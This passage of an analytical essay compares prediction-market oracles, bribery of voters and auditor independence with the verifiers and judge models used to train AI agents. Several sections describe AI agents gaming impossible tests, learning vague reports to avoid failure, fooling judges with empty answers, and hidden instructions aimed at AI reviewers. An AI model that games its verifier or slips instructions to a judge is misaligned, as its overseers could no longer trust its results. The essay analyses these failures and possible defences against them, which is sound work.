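Voting results don't show how many people had a say. In a 2025 count that Rahman and colleagues report, five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes, and the top 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass any answer alone. The five could also block any answer, since a result needs 65% and only 54.4% would remain without them. One person may own several wallets, which would make the concentration worse, while a single wallet may vote on behalf of many small holders. Large holders who agree may also have read the same evidence. But the focal-point argument assumes a crowd in which each voter has to guess what the rest will do, and a voter with a tenth of the stake is partly guessing the effect of their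 own vote.

### Disputes about facts and about wording

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market with about $7 million in trading on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Someone proposed Yes as the answer, others disputed it, and Yes won the vote. Liu and colleagues say public evidence showed no qualifying agreement at that point. According to a news report they cite, Polymarket called the result an "unprecedented" governance attack by a large holder of UMA's token.

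They treat this as a dispute about fact, and that seems mostly right. "Agree" leaves some room for argument, since governments often announce that they agree before they sign anything. But if no deal met the terms of the question, a competent and disinterested reader would have answered "too early" or, after the deadline, No. During 2025, UMA raised the level of agreement that a result needs to 65%. A narrow majority is no longer enough, though the 13 largest wallets together can still reach the threshold.

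A Polymarket question asked whether Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025. In June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers. There were plenty of photographs, but traders disagreed about whether the outfit was a suit, and the market eventually resolved to No. More photographs wouldn't have settled the dispute, because the question didn't define a suit precisely enough to cover what he wore.

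Even this case involved a question of fact, which was whether the deadline had passed. On 4 July, a post on UMA's forum called for penalties against voters, accusing them of coordinating to vote "too early" in bad faith after the deadline had passed. If the accusation was accurate, those votes were wrong under any definition of a suit.

In 2026, Polymarket traders disputed a market on whether Strategy, a company with large Bitcoin holdings, would sell Bitcoin by a deadline. Strategy sold some in May, before the deadline, but disclosed the sale only afterwards. The market settled on No, and in July traders sued Polymarket over the decision. The difficulty was whether a sale counts if nobody outside the company could have known about it by the deadline. A literal reader would say it does, while somebody who has to close markets on time would prefer to go by what was public at the deadline.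 Either rule would have worked if the question had stated it clearly.

Such disputes can involve large sums. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reports that a market on peace with Iran was stuck in June 2026 because the contract required "permanent" peace and the parties had reached an interim agreement. Once people have lost money, complaints about wording also tend to mix with complaints about manipulation. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) covers a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for deciding outcomes is open to manipulation.

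The two kinds of dispute need different remedies. If voters get a fact wrong, someone with better evidence can show it, and penalising them makes sense. If the wording allows two answers, there may be no error to penalise, and taking tokens from the minority only punishes them for reading the question differently. Liu and colleagues accept this limit on their own work. They recommend preventing unclear questions by specifying the data source, the cut-off time and the treatment of odd cases before trading starts.

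### A second tier above the vote

For questions with a definite answer, Liu and colleagues propose a review after the vote. The market would pay out at once, but the winning voters' stake would stay locked for a while. Anyone who thought the result was wrong could post a bond to have a trusted reviewer check it. Even if the reviewer found a clear error, the payout would stand, but the voters responsible would lose stake, which would help compensate the people they had harmed.

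The design also pays voters for checking. In a simulation based on past Polymarket and UMA data, a reward of about $120 attracted enough stake for 99% of the markets that the system accepted. The reward needed was about $20 if checking was cheap and $480 if it was expensive, compared with a $750 bond.

The security proof assumes that somebody reports every manipulated result in time and that the reviewer always judges correctly. The first assumption is plausible when a lot of money is at stake. The second shifts the oracle problem to the reviewer. A reviewer who sees only a few cases can spend far longer on each than token holders could over 3,323 votes, but still has to rely on reports.

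### A right of appeal for AI agents

Millidge argues that the tests behind the Hugging Face attack, like OpenAI's timestamp task, were impossible to complete as intended. The agents lacked files they needed and could tell this almost from the start, so they had nearly the whole attempt to look for a way around the problem. The August 2026 essay that called verifiers crude utility oracles therefore proposes a right to appeal as a legitimate way out. Millidge calls the scheme speculative.

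Under the proposal, an agent could stop at any point and object that its task is impossible or unclear. It would have to attach evidence that a verifier can check, such as proof that a file is missing, or ask the smallest question that would clear up the ambiguity. It could also appeal against the verifier. Verifiers fail in ordinary ways, such as returning the same verdict every time, requiring a format missing from the instructions, or rejecting a formula equivalent to the expected one.

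A separate, fairly cheap model would accept the appeal, reject it or pass it to a more expensive model, and a person would be the last level of appeal. The first model has to be different from the original verifier, which would probably repeat its mistake. Millidge also suggests that the judge form a first opinion without reading the agent's case, so that a later stage can check whether a persuasive appeal swayed the verdict.

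The amount of human review depends on how often agents appeal. Suppose agents appeal in 2% of 50,000 attempts and the models settle nine in ten of those appeals, leaving 100 for people. At 47 minutes each, the time it took to label a trajectory in *OSReward*, the work would take about 78 hours. If agents appealed in 20% of attempts, it would take about 780 hours.

An agent could easily learn to appeal whenever a task is hard. UMA discourages bad proposals with a bond and a track record. Millidge would have the agent state a probability *p* that its appeal will succeed, and then score that number. One such score, the Brier score, charges a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if the appeal succeeds and *p*² if it fails. If the real chance of success is *q*, the average penalty is

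(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The agent can't change the second term by changing its answer, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Exaggerating therefore raises the agent's average penalty. If its appeal has a 30% chance of succeeding, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 30% and 0.57 for reporting 90%. The agent can also express a mild doubt at little risk, whereas a person facing a fixed $750 bond must either post the full amount or stay silent.

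This gives the agent a reason to stay silent, because every uncertain appeal carries some penalty and silence carries none. Millidge proposes making the agent state a probability at random moments, and also planting tasks that the designers know to be impossible and penalising the agent if it doesn't object. An agent might learn to recognise the planted tasks and appeal only on those, so the random checks have to continue.

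A version of the beauty contest also arises here, because the score rewards the agent for predicting whether the judge will uphold an appeal, and the judge may be wrong. If a judge always rejects complaints about missing files, a well-calibrated agent will report a near-zero probability that such an appeal will be upheld, even when the files are missing. Millidge acknowledges that the score measures agreement with other parts of the system and can't guarantee the truth.

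### "Unresolved" as an outcome

Most verifiers have to return a pass or a fail. Millidge proposes a third outcome, "unresolved", for attempts where the task was unclear or the judges couldn't decide. The laboratory could then study those attempts without training on them.

The vote records suggest that a "too early" verdict might be useful, since it was the most common decision in a system that allowed it. Suppose an agent has to get a refund from an airline that takes five days to process refunds. A verifier that must decide the same day can pass the attempt because the agent sent the form, or fail it because no money has arrived. Either verdict would be a guess, but the agent would be trained on it as if it were known to be correct.

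Leaving a question open also does much less harm in training than in a market. A laboratory that discards one attempt out of thousands loses a little computing time, but traders can't collect their money until the market settles, and OpenZeppelin notes that nothing in UMA's new contracts limits how long that may take.

It may still distort what the agent learns. If failures make a behaviour less likely and unresolved attempts have no effect, an agent that is about to fail does better by making its result impossible to judge. Training could then favour vague reports and missing evidence. A laboratory would have to track how often each kind of task ends unresolved, and treat a rising share as a possible sign of reward hacking.

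### Tests of escalation

Nobody appears to have tested Millidge's whole scheme, but there is some evidence on settling easy cases cheaply and passing on the rest. Kota gave three language models the same news sources and asked each to answer 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already settled. All three agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and on those they matched Kalshi's answer 97.87% of the time. Kota proposes settling such questions automatically and sending the others to people.

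The best method of combining the three models' answers was right on 83.43% of all the questions, which implies that it was right on only about 71% of those Kota would have passed on to people. Disagreement and low confidence therefore did pick out the harder questions. But no people judged those questions, so the study measured the sorting and not the accuracy of the full system. The unanimous answers also included roughly 12 errors, which no later stage would have caught.

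*VeriCUA* is closer to agent training. Its judge can call on a probe when its verdict is uncertain, and this escalation improved the verdicts by adding new evidence, which probably matters more than a second opinion on the same recording.

Neither test included an agent that was learning to exploit the rule for escalation. The Kalshi questions could not change in ways that made three models confidently wrong, whereas training would reinforce any behaviour that had that effect. Millidge's scheme includes occasional audits of attempts that nobody has flagged, partly for this reason.

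### The last verifier

Millidge's own main objection is that somebody has to check the verifier that hears the appeals, and every verifier is fallible. More levels of appeal make it harder for an agent to get away with cheating, because a false result has to survive each one, but they can't supply information that nobody has. If the designers never decided whether a shortcut was acceptable, a higher judge can only make the decision for them.

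Prediction markets have the same regress. Under Polymarket's newer contracts, an administrator or arbitrator at the company can settle a market directly if UMA's process gets stuck. Rahman and colleagues treat the courts as the final step, and note that a court wouldn't stop a wrong outcome but could award compensation to the people harmed.

Millidge suggests letting a laboratory's last verifier return an attempt to an earlier point and run it again, perhaps with a small change, which token holders and courts can't do. If the agent says that a file was missing, the verifier can add the file and see whether the agent now does the work honestly. This would settle many disputes about fact, but not one like the dispute over Zelensky's jacket, because rerunning the event would produce the same photographs and the same argument.

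## Bribery and pressure on attesters

The question about Zelensky's jacket was hard even for voters who wanted to answer correctly. In other disputes, somebody gives voters false evidence or a reason to answer incorrectly.

*Bribery* offers an attester a gain for a particular answer, whether or not it is true, and *coercion* threatens a loss for any other answer. *Persuasion* changes what the attester believes about the facts or the question. Bribed and coerced attesters both know that their answer is false, while a persuaded attester thinks it is true. An oracle's rules can't simply forbid persuasion, because honest evidence also persuades.

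A stake helps against bribery and coercion. If a voter expects to lose $10,000 for a false answer, the bribe or threat has to outweigh that loss. A stake helps much less against persuasion, because a voter who trusts a forged document doesn't expect to lose anything.

People forge evidence for prediction markets. In October 2024, Polymarket traders bet on whom an HBO documentary would name as Bitcoin's inventor. Rahman and colleagues found that most of the true reports moved the prices, but a fake leaked email and fake closing credits barely did. This result is encouraging, but these traders only had to wait a few days for the broadcast, while voters in a disputed market often have no such event to wait for.

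### The price of a false answer

UMA designed its original voting system to keep the cost of corruption above the profit from corruption, which is the most an attacker could make by controlling the oracle's answers. UMA's *The Economics of Truth* (2025) equates the cost of corruption with the price of truth.

Suppose a false answer would earn a group of attackers $7 million. Voters have staked $10 million in total, and an answer needs 65% of the stake to win, so the attackers must put $6.5 million behind the false answer. Even if they lose all of it, they make $500,000. In general, if the gain is π and an answer needs a share α of the stake, the total stake should be at least π/α. Here that is $7 million / 0.65, or about $10.8 million.

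An attacker's gain is hard to measure. In UMA's original design, each contract reported how much an attacker could make from it, and UMA added up the figures. But anyone can write another contract that relies on the same answers without telling UMA. UMA's *Known Issues* calls this "parasitic usage" and acknowledges that it makes the total too low. Private bets on the same event also make the total too low.

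More fundamentally, the example is wrong to assume that the attackers lose their $6.5 million. Under a system like UMA's, the winning vote becomes the official answer, so if the attackers win, the program counts their votes as correct and penalises the honest minority. Their stake is at risk only if they fail. Requiring more stake makes it harder to win, but a winning attacker still loses none of it.

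UMA's defence is that the attackers own tokens, which people won't want once the oracle has given a false answer. UMA assumes in its documentation that the token becomes worthless after a successful attack. If so, the attackers lose $6.5 million. But if one bad result lowers the price by only 10%, they lose $650,000 and gain $7 million. Liu and colleagues object that this loss isn't tied to what an attacker gains from a particular market, and that none of it compensates the people who were cheated. Rahman and colleagues add that a lower token price makes the next attack cheaper.

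Instead of buying tokens, an attacker may be able to bribe holders to vote falsely. In an example from *Known Issues*, $100 of tokens earns 10 cents for a correct vote when everybody is honest. If half the voters take the bribe, the honest half share the same pool of rewards and earn 20 cents each. Each small holder can reason that their own vote won't decide whether the attack succeeds, so a bribe of slightly more than 20 cents is the better offer, even though the whole $100 becomes worthless if it does succeed.

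UMA proposed that holders could vote to raise the reward whenever somebody offered a bribe. Attackers would expect this and not try. The proposal seems a reasonable answer to a public bribe, but holders can't outbid a private one they don't know about.

### A bribe that costs nothing if it succeeds

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) contains the best-known argument about bribing voters, which comes from the computer scientist Andrew Miller. In a simple vote, everyone who matches the majority earns a reward *P* and everyone else earns nothing. An attacker promises to pay *P* plus a small extra amount, epsilon, to anyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the false answer loses.

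With a reward of $10 and an extra $1, a voter's earnings are:

| | Vote for the truth | Vote for the false answer, no promise | Vote for the false answer, with the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth wins | $10 | $0 | $11 |
| The false answer wins | $0 | $10 | $10 |

With the promise, the false answer pays more in both rows. If every voter chooses the answer that pays more, the false answer wins and the attacker owes nothing. Voters don't have to expect the attack to succeed, because the attacker has taken on the risk of failure.

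The argument assumes that the attacker has enough money to make the promise believable and that voters do believe it. It also assumes that voters care mainly about these payments and that each thinks their own vote is unlikely to decide the result. Buterin applied the same reasoning to Bitcoin mining, where it also predicts trouble, and acknowledged that Bitcoin had survived anyway. One possible reason he gave is that there are enough altruists to make attackers unsure of winning.

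Paul Sztorc suggested requiring large deposits from voters and taking more of the minority's deposits the closer the vote is. In an almost even vote, the minority would lose everything. If each voter deposits $1,000, an attacker has to promise each one more than $1,000 instead of $11. Buterin considered this the best simple fix, though it only raises the amount of money an attacker needs. UMA's penalty at launch was 0.1% of a voter's stake, far smaller than Sztorc proposed.

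Buterin also considered letting each round of voting decide who earns the rewards from the previous round. In theory, an attacker would then have to corrupt every future round too. But if voters expect the attacker to win one later round, they have a reason to cooperate with the attacker in all the rounds before it. Another idea was for voters to split almost evenly, with the true answer narrowly winning, so that the group could collect both the reward and the bribe. Each voter would still earn more by switching to the bribed side, and if enough did so, the false answer would win.

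### Published replies and a test with real bribes

In a LessWrong discussion under *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)* (DanielVarga, 2015), a commenter named Woett objected that the false vote isn't always the better one. In the discussion's example with 99 players, if the other 98 split 49–49, the last player's vote decides the result. Voting for the false answer makes it win, so the attacker doesn't have to pay.

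Buterin replied that such exact splits are unrealistic with many players, and that it is safer to assume no voter is ever decisive. If each of the other 98 voters tosses a fair coin, they split 49–49 about 8% of the time. If each has a 60% chance of choosing one particular side, they do so about 1% of the time. Buterin's assumption is therefore fairly good for a large crowd of small voters, but much worse for UMA, where five wallets controlled nearly half of the votes. A holder that large can't ignore how their own vote affects the result or the value of their tokens. An attacker would also have far fewer people to approach with an ordinary bribe.

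*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, points out that somebody usually stands to lose what the attacker would gain, and that person can make a counter-offer. A failed attempt is also expensive. If 499 of 1,000 voters accept an $11 promise and the false answer narrowly loses, the attacker still owes $5,489. Attackers who don't know how much money the other side has may therefore not try. But this defence favours whoever has more money, which needn't be the side telling the truth. According to a reply to the post, both sides made offers of this kind to shareholders in a corporate takeover fight, *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum*.

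Kleros, an online arbitration service, draws jurors at random from people who have deposited its token, and each appeal brings in a larger panel. In a pilot, people submitted pictures for a list of "doges", the dog from a popular internet joke. Several submitted pictures of cats and promised jurors a bribe of the kind Miller described, guaranteed by a smart contract. According to Kleros' *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2*, jurors who were guaranteed the bribe voted for the cat in 33 of 163 votes. In the last round of the biggest case, the count was 24 of 122.

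About four in five votes went against the attacker, whereas Miller's argument predicts that almost all would favor the attacker. In another case, the attacker won the second round 2–1. A member of the community appealed, and a third panel, which was offered no bribe, rejected the cat 14–0.

Kleros calculates that this result would be extremely unlikely if half of the deposited tokens belonged to people willing to take the bribe. The calculation treats the votes as independent, but the pool had only 49 addresses, and most jurors who were drawn more than once either always took the bribe or always refused it. The jurors were mostly people who wanted Kleros to succeed. Others may not have understood the offer or trusted the attacker's contract, and several said the bribes were too small. The pilot is good evidence that voters care about more than money, but we can infer little from it about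 what strangers would do for thousands of dollars.

### Punishing a majority that wins

A second post, *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015), compares two votes. In one, the truth is B and 80% of the voters honestly choose it. In the other, the truth is A, but 80% choose B because they are attackers or have been bribed. The program receives the same votes in both cases, so it needs information from outside the vote to punish the liars in the second case without also punishing the honest majority in the first.

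Buterin proposed letting users settle disputed votes. After a vote, anyone could post a very large deposit to claim that the result was wrong. The voting system would then split into two copies, one for each answer, and each copy would reward the voters who had chosen its answer. Users would take their future questions to the copy where truthful voters held more of the stake, leaving the liars with worthless tokens on the other copy.

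Users can't study every question, so the split is only for emergencies. It also works only if the voting system doesn't control outside assets. A program can copy its own token, but a prediction market holding $7 million can't pay the full amount to both sides.

Liu and colleagues rely instead on the trusted reviewer from the previous section, who can take attackers' stake even if they win. Before each vote, the design also checks that this punishment would be large enough. It estimates the possible gain from the money still bet on the market, and voters say how much stake they will commit. The vote goes ahead only if the commitments reach π/α.

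This is enough to make an attack on a single market unprofitable. The committed stake is at least π/α, and attackers need at least a share α of it, so they lose at least α × π/α = π. When the same stake backs several markets, it must not be counted twice. For example, a voter with $1 million could back either of two markets that need $600,000 each, but couldn't back both alone. The design divides each market's requirement among its voters in proportion to their commitments, and no voter's total across all markets may exceed what that voter has. Liu and colleagues prove that no group of voters can then profit from a false result, even if its members have bet on the markets.

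The proof assumes that each question has one correct answer and that anyone who checks will find it, but both assumptions fail for a case like Zelensky's jacket. It also assumes prompt appeals, a reliable reviewer, and a high enough estimate of π.

The team tested the design on 3,029 Polymarket markets disputed before June 2026. In 24 of them, the design required more stake than all of UMA's voters had. Liu and colleagues count this as a security finding about UMA itself, because they estimate that an attack there could have earned more than the stake needed to control the vote.

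For the other markets, the rewards given in the previous section depend on what it costs a voter to check an answer. The reward of about $20 assumes an average cost of 20 cents, roughly the price of a web search by an AI agent, and the reward of about $120 assumes $1, or five minutes of a person's time. The rewards can be this low because a voter's cost doesn't depend on the size of their stake, so one or a few large holders are often enough.

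The costs are guesses, since voting records don't show how long people spend checking. The required reward rises in proportion to these costs. If a dispute took two hours to research at the same $12 an hour, the required reward would be roughly $2,900, which is well above the $750 bond but small compared with the sums in the largest markets.

### The journalist whose report decided a bet

On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh and injured nobody. Polymarket had a market on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and its rules excluded intercepted missiles. People who had bet on No therefore wanted the explosion to have come from fragments of an intercepted missile.

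In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill me*, Fabian (2026) describes all three kinds of pressure. It began with polite emails meant to persuade him that only fragments had fallen, and he answered that the footage showed a warhead exploding. Somebody then circulated a forged reply in which he appeared to promise a correction. Later, a journalist at another outlet passed on an acquaintance's request to change the story. The acquaintance admitted betting on the market and offered the journalist a share of the winnings for convincing Fabian.

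The threats came from someone calling himself Haim, who wrote that Fabian was about to cost him and others $900,000 and that they would spend at least as much to "finish" him. Haim mentioned Fabian's parents and siblings and offered him money. Fabian went to the police and did not change the report. Polymarket condemned the threats, said it had banned the accounts of everyone involved and promised to give their details to the authorities.

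The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), a Washington Post story, explains why a single report mattered. The Israeli military's daily summary mentioned no missile strike, and under the market's rules "No" would win if nobody could confirm one within 48 hours. About $200,000 was at stake at the end of 10 March, and traders bet another $7 million while the result was disputed. The market was still open on 16 March, when one trader stood to win $1.6 million from a "Yes" and two others about $400,000 each from a "No".

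Fabian was a source, not an attester, because he never reported anything to Polymarket or UMA. He had posted no stake, earned no fee and at first didn't know the market existed. He told the Post that he had considered changing the story, since the detail hardly mattered to anyone else, but expected the gamblers to come back with more demands.

Stakes protect voters' answers, but not the sources voters read. If Fabian had given in, voters could have read the altered report and honestly voted No. The reviewer in Liu and colleagues' design might have read it too and found nothing to punish. Ten times as much stake wouldn't have made Fabian safer, and could even have made him a more attractive target by making the voters more expensive to corrupt than he was.

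The case also shows how quickly the gain from a false answer can grow. Liu and colleagues estimated this gain in their simulation from the money in a market when somebody first disputed the result. In this case, most of the betting seems to have come after the explosion. A market could stop trading once the event is over, so that an argument about the evidence doesn't attract millions of dollars more in bets. It could also rely on reports as they stood before the dispute began, although it would then miss some honest corrections.

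It is hard to know how common such pressure is, because a journalist who accepted the money would have no reason to write about it. Fabian asked Polymarket whether it knew of similar incidents, and the company didn't answer.

### What corresponds to a bribe for a judge model

A judge model can't spend money and has no family to threaten. If an offer or threat in a message changes its verdict, the text alone caused the change, and nobody has to pay or carry anything out. All three kinds of pressure therefore amount to something like persuasion. The people who write the model's instructions and label its training data can still take ordinary bribes.

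The judges in *OSReward* were sensitive even to an agent's ordinary account of its work. Some authors have addressed AI judges directly. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding instructions in 17 research manuscripts, from authors at 14 institutions, that told AI reviewers to give a favourable review and were normally invisible to human readers. This shows that the authors thought the instructions might work, but not that any of the papers got a better review.

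Better evidence that models follow such instructions came from the organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. In 2026 they hid harmless instructions of their own in submitted papers to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. Hundreds of reviews contained the wording specified in the instructions.

The problem can also arise in training without anyone planning it. Zhao and colleagues, in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), found that judge models often accepted a few introductory words, with no solution, as an answer to a reasoning problem. They noticed this when a training run collapsed. The model had stopped solving the problems and produced these empty answers instead, because the judge rewarded them.

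An attacker has to bribe each voter, and usually has to pay again for the next vote, but a text that sways a judge model may work on thousands of attempts at no extra cost. The main expense is finding that text, and in training the laboratory itself pays for the many attempts the agent makes in finding it.

Prediction markets would face the same problem if they replaced voters with language models. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2025 Chainlink study in which models correctly answered 89.3% of 1,660 Polymarket questions, including 99.7% of the sports questions and 84.3% of the politics questions. The models did well on past questions, but once a model's answer decides who gets paid, traders have a reason to write text meant to influence that answer. Rahman and colleagues warn about this kind of manipulation, and about loops in which AI systems write the news, trade on it and then settle the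 markets.

### What retraining can replace

A judge model has no stake, because a laboratory can't take away anything the model would have acted to protect. But the laboratory can retrain the model, which changes its later verdicts. Zhao and colleagues added empty answers, labelled as wrong, to a judge's training data, and the resulting judge almost never accepted such answers.

Retraining can make a model better at reading evidence, while a voter who honestly misreads the evidence and loses a $1,000 stake may read no better the next time. In this respect, retraining is better than taking a stake, and it is a good remedy for ordinary mistakes and known tricks.

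Retraining doesn't deter anyone. A stake can stop a voter from lying, even in a way nobody has anticipated, but retraining begins only after someone has found the fault. By then the agent may have learned from thousands of false passes. The laboratory can return to an earlier version of the agent if it knows when the trouble started.

Retraining also requires correct labels. If the laboratory takes them from the judge's own verdicts, or from people who have read the same misleading text, retraining may reinforce the error. This is the same problem as Buterin's bribed majority, because no one can tell from the verdicts alone which ones are wrong.

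A laboratory could penalize the agent instead. Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.09, as in the earlier example of a hard booking task, and a false report earns 1 unless an audit catches it. If the laboratory audits 5% of attempts and catches every false report among them, the penalty has to exceed 17.2 points for honest work to earn more on average (0.95 − 0.05 × 17.2 = 0.09). Such a large and rare penalty would make training unstable. It would also make the audit part of the reward, so the agent could learn to get past the auditor as well.

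Limiting what the agent can say to the judge seems more promising. For a flight booking, the judge can read the airline's record and ignore the agent's closing message. This is much harder when the work is text, such as a manuscript or a business plan, because the judge has to read it. The airline's record could also contain text the agent entered, for instance in a field for special requests.

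## Auditors and who pays them

An audit is an attestation by a named person or firm that has access to the evidence, judges it by a known standard and has a reputation to lose. When an accounting firm signs a company's accounts, for instance, it has examined the ledgers and applied accounting rules, and it may lose other clients if the accounts turn out to be false. Auditors are therefore more exposed than UMA voters, who can be identified only by a wallet address, or judge models, which have nothing to lose.

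An auditor can depend on the party it inspects in several ways. Suppose a restaurant needs a hygiene certificate. If the owner chooses the inspector, the owner can shop around for a lenient one, so the inspector lacks *independence of appointment*. If the city chooses the inspector but the owner sets the fee after reading the report, the inspector lacks *independence of pay*. If the city chooses and pays the inspector but the owner keeps one cold store locked, the inspector lacks *independence of access*, and even an honest one can certify only the rest of the kitchen.

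### The experiment in Gujarat

The clearest evidence on how auditors are appointed and paid comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution board (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to measure its pollution in three seasons of the year. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the board could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. But auditors and plants both said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. This was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors had presumably not taken them. The board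 distrusted the reports and gave them little more than a formal review.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit this kind of audit. Half the plants in each region, chosen at random, kept the old arrangement. For the other half, four things changed:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
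3. A separate technical agency repeated a random 20% of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage but not which plants the agency would visit.
4. From the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how accurate the agency's measurements showed their readings to be.

Towards the end, the agency measured a random sample of the plants under the old arrangement for comparison. In 29% of the audits at those plants, auditors falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they presumably looked less suspicious than a very low reading would have. Under the new arrangement, such false reports were 23 percentage points less common, a fall of about 80%.

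Some auditors worked for plants in both groups, and they reported more truthfully under the new arrangement. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants in the treated group also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary), according to a separate survey about six months after the last audit visit. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from a truthful report because the board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Better audits might have changed little if the board had gone on ignoring them.

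Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them mattered. Randomly assigning auditors might have been enough, because a plant could no longer dismiss an auditor over an unwelcome number. The higher fee might have given auditors a position worth protecting, or the repeat measurements might have mattered most. Some evidence, though not from the randomized comparison, suggests that linking pay to accuracy helped in the second year. The team also cites a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. It is therefore doubtful that a higher fee alone would have worked.

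Testing every combination of the four changes would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, probably too few plants per group for a clear answer. Without that test, anyone who copies only one of the changes is guessing that it was the one that worked.

### Arthur Andersen and the value of a reputation

Auditors can reasonably defend being paid by the companies they audit. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients, who pay for its signature because investors trust it. If the firm were caught signing a false report, many of those clients could leave, so no single client's fee should be worth the risk.

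Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, seemed to be in this position. In 2000 it earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron, slightly more than half of it for work other than auditing. That was under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion. Andersen still approved accounts that Enron had to restate in late 2001, shortly before it went bankrupt, and Andersen employees destroyed documents about Enron as regulators began to investigate. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but this came too late to save the business.

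The defence treats the firm as a single decision-maker. Enron was a small client for Andersen as a whole but a very large one for its Houston office, so the partners there had far more to lose from upsetting Enron than the firm as a whole did. Still, Andersen's collapse gave every other accounting firm a reason to be careful, and one scandal doesn't show that reputation usually fails to keep auditors honest.

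Reputation keeps auditors honest only if false reports are discovered and customers want true ones. In Gujarat the board rarely followed up on reports, and a plant looking for a cheap certificate might have preferred an auditor with a reputation for leniency. Investors do want accurate information, but who pays may still matter. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors, that rated the same companies. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

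After Enron, the United States created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies. Three former heads of the securities regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

### The arithmetic of random checks

Repeating every measurement in Gujarat would have meant paying for every audit twice. Checking a random sample is cheaper, and it can still deter cheating if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating.

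Suppose an auditor gains $500 by inventing a report, and an agency rechecks 20% of reports. If a recheck always exposes an invented report, the penalty has to exceed $2,500 to deter this, because 20% of $2,500 is $500. But pollution changes from week to week, so an honest report may not match the recheck. If the agency can prove that a report was invented in only half of the cases it rechecks, the chance of a penalty falls to 10% and the penalty has to exceed $5,000.

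The type of penalty matters as well as its size. Suppose every recheck is conclusive and the only penalty is the loss of a licence worth $3,000. Inventing one report doesn't pay, because the auditor gains $500 and loses $600 on average. But Gujarat allowed an audit team to cover 15 plants a year. If the agency does its checks at the end of the year, a team that invents all 15 reports gains $7,500. It has a 96% chance of being caught at least once, but it can lose the licence only once, so its average loss is about $2,900, far less than its gain. A fine for each false report would fix this, provided the auditor can pay it.

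An inspector can also test an auditor by changing what the auditor measures. The economist David Rahman proposed in 2012 that an employer make such changes secretly and at random, then check whether the monitor reports them. Millidge's planted impossible tasks apply a similar idea to AI agents. Duflo and colleagues considered repeat measurements a good substitute for such changes in Gujarat, since pollution already varies somewhat at random.

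### When the party checked is a model in training

Gujarat's auditors could respond to the 20% figure before anyone had caught them. A model in training mostly learns from the rewards it has already received. If a laboratory audits 5% of attempts and penalises every false report it finds, the first penalty comes on average with the 20th false report, and there is a 36% chance that the first 20 all go undetected. Each undetected report reinforces false reporting, and raising the penalty doesn't help until the model first receives it.

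When the penalty does arrive, it may also discourage honest behaviour. An agent might spend 300 steps searching honestly for a flight and then invent the booking in its last message. If one score covers the whole attempt, training discourages the search along with the lie. Over many attempts, the effect on the honest steps should slowly fade, since they also appear in successful bookings.

The laboratory could tell the agent about the audits, as the researchers in Gujarat told the auditors. That would help only if the agent had already learned to act on such warnings, and METR's tests of different prompts give little reason to assume it has. It is easier in training to keep the agent from knowing which attempts will be audited, because the laboratory can choose them after they have finished.

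In a closer analogy with Gujarat, the agent is the plant and the verifier is the auditor. The agency's repeat measurements checked the auditors, and the plants reduced their pollution once the audits became more reliable. Similarly, a laboratory could use its sample of phone calls to the airline to find and fix the judge model's mistakes before training continues, in which case the calls wouldn't have to deter the agent.

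The agent can't choose its own judge model, so in that respect appointment is less of a problem than in Gujarat. But its developers can, and a team under pressure to show progress might try several verifiers and keep the one that produces the fastest-rising scores, which could simply be the most lenient. Having another team choose the verifier would reduce that temptation, though both teams would still work for the same company.

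### Assessors inside AI companies

Outside organisations have recently begun to check the companies' work from inside. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside OpenAI: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

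The table compares two of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Anthropic chose METR. | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each member of its team. |
| Pay | No money, but free use of AI models | No money, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace. |
| Access | "Employee-like" | A handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts and safety documents. OpenAI decides on further requests. |
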